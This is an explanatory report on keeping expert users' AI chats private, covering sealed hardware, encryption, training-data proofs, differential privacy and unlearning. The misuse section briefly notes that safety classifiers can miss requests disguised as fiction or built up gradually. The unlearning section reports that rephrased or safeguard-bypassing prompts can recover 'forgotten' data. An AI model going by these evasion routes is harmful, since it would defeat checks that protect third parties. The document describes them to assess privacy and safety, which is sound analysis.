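All three attacks required physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the provider, which owns the servers or rents them from their owner. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against this kind of attack. Meta's technical paper also excludes from its scope any attack that needs the hardware vendors' collusion, and acknowledges that the GPUs Meta uses don't encrypt their own memory.

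Companies can make these attacks harder to carry out. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system would accept a report from any suitable AMD chip, including one in an attacker's possession. In response, Meta restricted which processors the system trusts and published the identities of approved machines. Apple keeps a permanent public record of the Google hardware in its system.

Hiding users' identities also limits the damage. Suppose an attacker has compromised one of 1,000 machines and can't choose which one the mathematician reaches. If she has 40 sessions, the chance that at least one reaches the compromised machine is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. But an attacker who wants good mathematics from anyone could read everything that reaches that machine and look for lemmas.

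To read a conversation, a provider would therefore have to open its servers, fit special equipment and keep the operation secret from its staff and auditors, which is very different from querying a database of chats. This is probably enough protection for most experts, though someone with a valuable chip design might not consider it sufficient.

### Running a model at home

The mathematician can avoid all of this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on her own computer. The model's maker doesn't learn that she is using it, and she doesn't need attestation because the text stays on her computer unless she connects the model to a search engine or another outside service.

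The drawback is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. The gap matters most on the hard problems that an expert would bring. She might hardly notice it when editing, translating or writing routine code.

Hardware is the other obstacle. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the size of each one. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 200 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so she would need at least three for the compressed model, at tens of thousands of dollars each. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only about 35 gigabytes when compressed and can run on a powerful workstation.

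A department could buy and share one server, but its administrators could then read users' chats. It could instead rent sealed machines and choose the model itself. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a system like this, designed around an H100, that uses the same attestation and temporary-key steps as Meta's. A university using it would not have to buy GPUs and could inspect the model as well as the code, but it would still have to trust NVIDIA and would be limited to open models.

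### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a provider could answer a question without ever decrypting it. In fully homomorphic encryption, operations on scrambled numbers correspond to operations on the original ones:

Decrypt( Encrypt(a) ⊕ Encrypt(b) ) = a + b

Decrypt( Encrypt(a) ⊗ Encrypt(b) ) = a × b

A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which can also approximate its other operations. The mathematician would encrypt her lemma on her laptop, and the provider would run the model on the encrypted numbers. Only she could decrypt the answer, so she wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

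The trouble with computing on encrypted numbers is that each operation takes far more work than an ordinary one, which makes it slow. Biderman and colleagues write that privacy techniques that preserve a model's quality are several orders of magnitude slower. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, a 30-second answer would take more than eight hours. Anderson and colleagues say the best known methods are "many orders of magnitude" from being efficient enough for AI.

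Another approach, multi-party computation, splits the data among several companies. To hide a number x, the user's computer picks a random number r and gives r to one company and x − r to the other. Each sees only a random-looking number. Each company can add hidden numbers on its own, but to multiply them the companies have to exchange messages, and a model with 8 billion parameters performs billions of multiplications for every token. The companies could also combine their numbers to reconstruct the text. Anderson and colleagues note that both techniques can already handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

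### Sealed Mode

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" that combines technical barriers with rules about use. A chatbot would offer a clearly labelled type of conversation for sensitive subjects. The provider wouldn't use these conversations for advertising, and wouldn't train on them except in narrow cases involving safety. It would delete them quickly, let staff read them only in exceptional cases, and keep a record each time. Any memory of earlier chats would stay inside the sealed conversations, where the user could see and delete it.

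His starting point was health, but an expert has similar needs. The memory would be especially useful to her because research problems last for months. It also distinguishes Sealed Mode from a temporary chat.

Most of these protections could still rest on the provider's promises. In the IAPP article, Christakis's sixth element is better control of staff access, with audit logs and independent review. A provider could introduce all of these and still be able to read the text. The version he later published with Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, replaces this element with encryption. Christakis and Swire (2026) judge in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta's design meets or exceeds nearly all of the proposal but gives up memory altogether. Christakis also wants independent checks, which could range from voluntary certification to a regulator's seal of approval.

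Feedback can expose part of a chat that the provider otherwise can't read. When a user reports a bad answer to Meta, the company receives that exchange in readable form. An expert who wants to keep her lemma private therefore has to avoid reporting bad answers about it, just as she has to avoid the thumbs-down button in ChatGPT.

### How can a provider stop misuse it can't see?

The most serious objection to sealed conversations is that criminals could use them too. Providers normally scan chats for people planning violence, writing malicious software or trying to make weapons, and a provider that can't read a chat can't warn the police about it. This risk grows as models become more capable, so providers have the most reason to monitor the models that experts most want.

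Much of the checking can move inside the sealed machine. As Christakis and Swire explain, the model can refuse a dangerous request there, and a separate classifier can block an answer the model would have given. The software can also temporarily lock out someone who keeps making such requests. Meta doesn't see the request, the classifier's score or the refusal. Google's system has similar filters in sealed machines.

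These checks can miss an attacker who disguises a request as fiction or builds up to it slowly, as they can in an ordinary chatbot. A sealed system also can't detect misuse spread across many requests, because it keeps no record of past conversations. Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days to detect this kind of misuse.

OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and was then testing it with early customers. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

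How much a signal could reveal depends on its size and on what triggers it. A warning with 16 possible values carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, far too little to contain a lemma. But even a single bit can be valuable. If a provider secretly added a check for "this user seems close to solving Navier–Stokes", it could use a positive result to decide where to send 10,000 agents. An expert therefore needs assurance about what the classifiers look for, as well as about who can read her text. Meta's design keeps the classifiers' results inside the sealed machine, but outsiders can't inspect the models.

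Some companies may also want people to review the worst cases. *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that a small, vetted team might see chats involving serious misuse, such as threats to someone's life. It points out that this raises the question of where the automated detection would run. If it ran inside a sealed machine that released only flagged chats, a mathematician would have little to fear, but a virologist might have more because her ordinary questions can resemble dangerous ones.

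She would also have trouble getting a mistake corrected. If a classifier inside a fully sealed system wrongly blocks her work on a pathogen, nobody at the company can see that it was legitimate research unless she sends them the conversation.

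## Can a provider prove what it did not train on?

No large provider appears to offer such a proof for its chatbot, and researchers have tested the methods for producing one mostly on small models. These methods can usually catch a company that lies about much of its training data, but they often miss a single added chat. Most also depend on wording, so they would miss a lemma rewritten in new notation. Differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change the result of training, covers ideas as well as wording. But it makes models noticeably worse, and the usual form of the bound is too weak to protect someone with many chats.

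To prove that it never used the mathematician's draft, a provider has to produce its entire training set and show that the model was trained on that set and nothing else. It also has to keep the set secret, because the set contains other people's conversations and much of the company's know-how. Proving that it did use a text is easier, because it only has to point to one place in its records.

Providers also train models on the output of other models. Suppose an older model was trained on her chats and then generated practice problems for a newer one. The newer model's training set could contain her lemma even if it included no user conversations. A complete proof would have to cover the older model's training data too.

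### What an auditor would have to see

The simplest approach is to let a trusted outsider investigate. Andreas Thom asked OpenAI whether Astra had trained on his chats or had access to them. An auditor could have answered both questions, but only with a great deal of material. With access logs alone, the auditor could have answered only the question about access.

To answer the training question, the auditor would need Thom's own copies of the chats. OpenAI would have to supply the data for every stage of Astra's training, including any tasks or rewritten answers based on conversations, and the logs showing which data each run used. The auditor could then search the data for passages similar in meaning to the chats and have a specialist in group theory read the closest ones. A specialist can recognise an argument in different notation, which most of the cryptographic methods can't do. But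 everyone else would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust that OpenAI had handed over everything.

Companies usually show their customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. These cover how a company manages security, such as who can open a database and how quickly a departing employee loses access. A company can pass while training on every chat its terms allow, so these documents don't prove what it did not train on.

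An audit of the opt-out would be narrower than an answer to Thom but much easier to repeat. The auditor could open ordinary accounts, turn off training, type in distinctive passages, and later search the company's training sets for those passages.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the training set

A company could also commit to its training set before training starts. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as a short fingerprint of a large piece of data. Once the company has made the commitment, it can't change the data, but it can prove what the data contains at any position without showing the rest.

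A common way to build one is a Merkle tree. The company hashes every text, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. If it first sorts the texts by their hashes, it can also prove that a text is not in the list. The hash of the mathematician's draft would belong between two neighbouring entries, so the company shows her those two and proves that nothing lies between them. With a billion texts, each entry needs about 30 hashes to connect it to the published one, so the proof takes up roughly two kilobytes. Someone also has to check that the list is in order, or the company could hide her draft in the wrong place.

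Hashes match only if the texts are identical, so changing one comma breaks the match. De-identifying the chat would also break it, because that removes her name. The company could instead hash every overlapping run of 50 tokens, which would catch copied passages but not a paraphrase.

A commitment also says nothing about the model. A dishonest company could publish the fingerprint of a clean dataset and train on another.

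### Checking the training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a model was trained on a given dataset. The company gives an auditor a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats only a few segments and relies on less demanding checks for the rest.

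The main check uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the company trained on d between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, M should jump at the fifth. The company must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the entire dataset, so changing a single character produces a different order. If it reports a false dataset, the jumps won't come in the order the dataset requires. When part of the training run looks suspicious, the auditor repeats that part and checks whether the weights end up close to the reported checkpoint.

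Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Their new checks added about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any retraining. The checks detected a run spliced together from two others, checkpoints that no training had produced, and data falsely claimed as training data. Retraining also revealed secretly added data when it made up 5% of one stretch of training.

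For an expert user, 5% is a large amount. Each stretch had about 490 million tokens, so the hidden data came to roughly 25 million tokens, equivalent to about 8,000 chats of 3,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest addition to a few stretches. The defences also don't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance and a provider might use the expert's lemma as a task.

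The auditor in this scheme sees all the data. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests instead having the company hand over only hashes and running the checks on computers both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to account for all of a company's computing, which would leave none for a secret training run. That might reveal a hidden model, but it might miss training on one extra chat, which takes almost no computing.

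*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to a model's weights. For each update, the software writes to a signed chain a hash of the batch of data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check whether they give the recorded result. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

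If a company slips undeclared text into m updates and the software repeats each update with probability q, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If q is 1%, meaning each update has a 1% chance of being repeated as a check, a company that tampers with 300 updates gets caught about 95% of the time. A company that adds the mathematician's chat to one update gets caught 1% of the time. Repeating every update would catch that too, but it would take roughly as much computation as training the model twice.

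The system also can't certify a model available only through an API, because the verifier needs at least the finished weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. The fast version further assumes that the company can't tamper with a deliberately obscured program running on its own machines.

### Sealed machines and zero-knowledge proofs

The sealed processors that can keep a provider from reading a chat can also provide evidence of what a model was trained on. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a sealed machine hashes each record as the training program reads it. It combines the hashes into one fingerprint, which is the same regardless of the order of the records. The machine then signs a report linking that fingerprint to the program and the finished model, so an outsider can check the link without seeing the data.

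This added less than 11% to common operations on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sealing also slowed training on eight newer GPUs by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure. They also tested a single machine, whereas leading models train across many.

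Unlike a list of hashes, a sealed machine could compare the mathematician's lemma with the whole training set by meaning. The company would load the comparison program, and the machine would sign the result. She would still have to trust the chip makers, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their analysis.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It lets anyone verify that a computation followed stated rules without seeing the private data. The company would prove that every update followed from the committed data and the previous weights. An outsider can check such a proof in seconds, but producing it is very slow. According to Xia and colleagues, one step of fine-tuning a small adapter on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At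 that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks, while the run itself would normally take well under an hour. Another system they list takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs.

With these proofs, it has also been easier to show that a model trained on a particular dataset than that it trained on nothing else, which is what an expert needs to know. *ZKPROV* (2025) shows that a model trained on an authorised dataset, such as approved medical records, without proving every training step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that although the data stays hidden, the proof reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

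*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that does not use the training history. The company commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them. The prototype took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that it covered, regardless of how long the original training lasted.

That could make the canary test easier to run on chatbots, where outsiders can't see the model's losses. A company could prove its model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings in the mathematician's list. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about a day and a half. The company would also have to show that its chatbot runs on the weights it committed to.

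### Differential privacy

With differential privacy, the provider may train on a text but has to limit the difference it makes. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M a training procedure with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

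"Any result" includes a model that states the mathematician's lemma in somebody else's notation. Suppose a model that never saw her record would state the lemma with a probability of one in a million. If ε is 2, differentially private training on the record can raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any such limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing can't weaken the differential privacy guarantee if it doesn't use her record.

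To do this, the training program works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total. The noise also hides useful information, and *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) says that the noise makes training less stable.

Google announced VaultGemma as the largest open-weight model, as of 2025, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a model with 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update used about 518,000 sequences to average out the noise added for privacy. The first three rows of the table come from that report, and the last from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored how much of each model's writing was factual.

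| Test, score in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google's researchers estimate that differentially private training sets a model back by roughly five years of progress. That would be a serious drawback for an expert, who wants the strongest model available. The gap may shrink, since *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that well-chosen settings achieve similar privacy and quality with 5 to 100 times less computing.

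Google found no memorized text when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized. Google's privacy guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record, and some documents could appear up to seven times.

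### Why epsilon 2 can mean nothing

The same accounting causes a bigger problem for expert users. Suppose a provider trained on chats with VaultGemma's guarantee, and the mathematician's chats filled 50 sequences. Under the general rule for groups of records, the bounds add up:

ε for k sequences = k × ε = 50 × 2 = 100

Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁴³, the formula now allows even a one-in-a-trillion event to become certain. It guarantees her nothing.

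The protection runs out well before 50 sequences. For k sequences, the allowance δ grows to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which passes 1 at 13 sequences, and from then on any training method would satisfy the inequality. A chat of 3,000 tokens fills about three sequences, so five such chats would reach that point. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that tighter bounds are known for the usual training method, so her real protection may extend to somewhat more sequences, but an advertised ε of 2 could still mislead her badly.

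An expert user needs a privacy guarantee per user, where the two datasets being compared, D and D′, differ by everything one person typed. A provider can cap the number of records it takes from each person and use the group privacy rule to extend a guarantee for single records to all of that person's records. Or it can average each person's effect on the weights into a single change, then limit that change and add noise. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* says protecting users is strictly harder than protecting single examples and needs significantly more noise. The paper concerns fine-tuning, and a model pre-trained at VaultGemma's scale with a guarantee per user doesn't appear to exist.

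Even a per-user bound covers only one person's chats, and people often share ideas. If she and four colleagues each discuss the lemma in their own chats, a per-user ε of 2 becomes 10 for the group of five. Because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a one-in-a-million chance could rise to about one in 45. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies a related case, in which one email belongs to several people and the same secret may occur in several emails. Its stronger definition treats a message as belonging to everyone associated with it. That definition could cover a chat in a shared project, but not a colleague's private chat, which has no recorded connection to her.

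She would also have to trust that the provider added the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a sealed processor generate the noise and spot-check the work of faster, unsealed GPUs, because training a large model entirely inside the older kind of sealed processor is often impractical. Among the systems that Xia and colleagues list, zero-knowledge proofs that the noise was added exist only for models with up to about 11 million parameters.

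### Removing a conversation after training

If a provider has already trained on the mathematician's chats, deleting the stored copies doesn't change the model. Each update from her chats adjusted many weights that other texts also adjusted, and every later update built on the result, so the provider can't locate her lemma in the model and erase it.

To remove a user's chats from a trained model, a provider could return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them and repeat the rest of the training without them. This is reliable but far too expensive to do for each request. Unlearning methods are meant to be cheaper. Some train the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, while others train it to answer that it doesn't know.

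Methods for making a model forget training data were still unreliable in 2026. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when someone rephrased the question, translated it or added a prompt designed to get past safeguards. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three standard methods quickly recovered the material after further fine-tuning on it. The paper's new method resisted this recovery better but still fell short of retraining the model without the material.

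The fine-tuning test gives the model the forgotten text again, so it doesn't show that a rival who has never seen the lemma could recover it. Rephrasing a question is a more realistic threat, because another mathematician might happen to word a question differently. To request unlearning, the mathematician who wrote the lemma would have to send it to the provider again.

A provider could plan for deletion by using chats only to train a separate adapter. To remove one user's chats, it could discard the adapter and train a new one without them, which would take a fraction of the compute needed to train a new model.

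### The methods compared

| Method | What it can prove | To whom | Cost | Offered by a large provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | The company manages security as it says | Customers who receive the report | An ordinary audit | Yes, commonly |
| Full audit of training data | The records supplied contain no trace of a chat or its ideas | The auditor, and anyone who trusts the auditor | Specialists' time and access to secret data | None apparent |
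| Commitment to the dataset | An exact text is not in the committed set | Anyone | Low | None apparent |
| Training transcript | The model broadly matches the declared data | An auditor who can see the data | 1.3% of training, plus some retraining | None apparent |
| Training Witnesses | The recorded updates used the declared data, with a small chance of missing a small addition | Someone with the finished weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | None apparent |
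| Training in a sealed machine | A particular program trained this model on this dataset | Anyone who trusts the chip makers | Up to 11% for the measurements and 10–13% for sealing | None apparent |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step followed from the committed data | Anyone | About 1,000 times the step itself | None apparent |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss | How well the model predicts chosen texts, including canaries | The auditor who chose them | About two minutes per text at 13 billion parameters | None apparent |
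| Differential privacy | One sequence, or one user, had a limited effect | Anyone who can verify the noise | A large loss of quality | Google, per sequence, in the open model VaultGemma |
| Unlearning | Nothing reliable without retraining | Nobody yet | Much less than retraining | None apparent for single chats |
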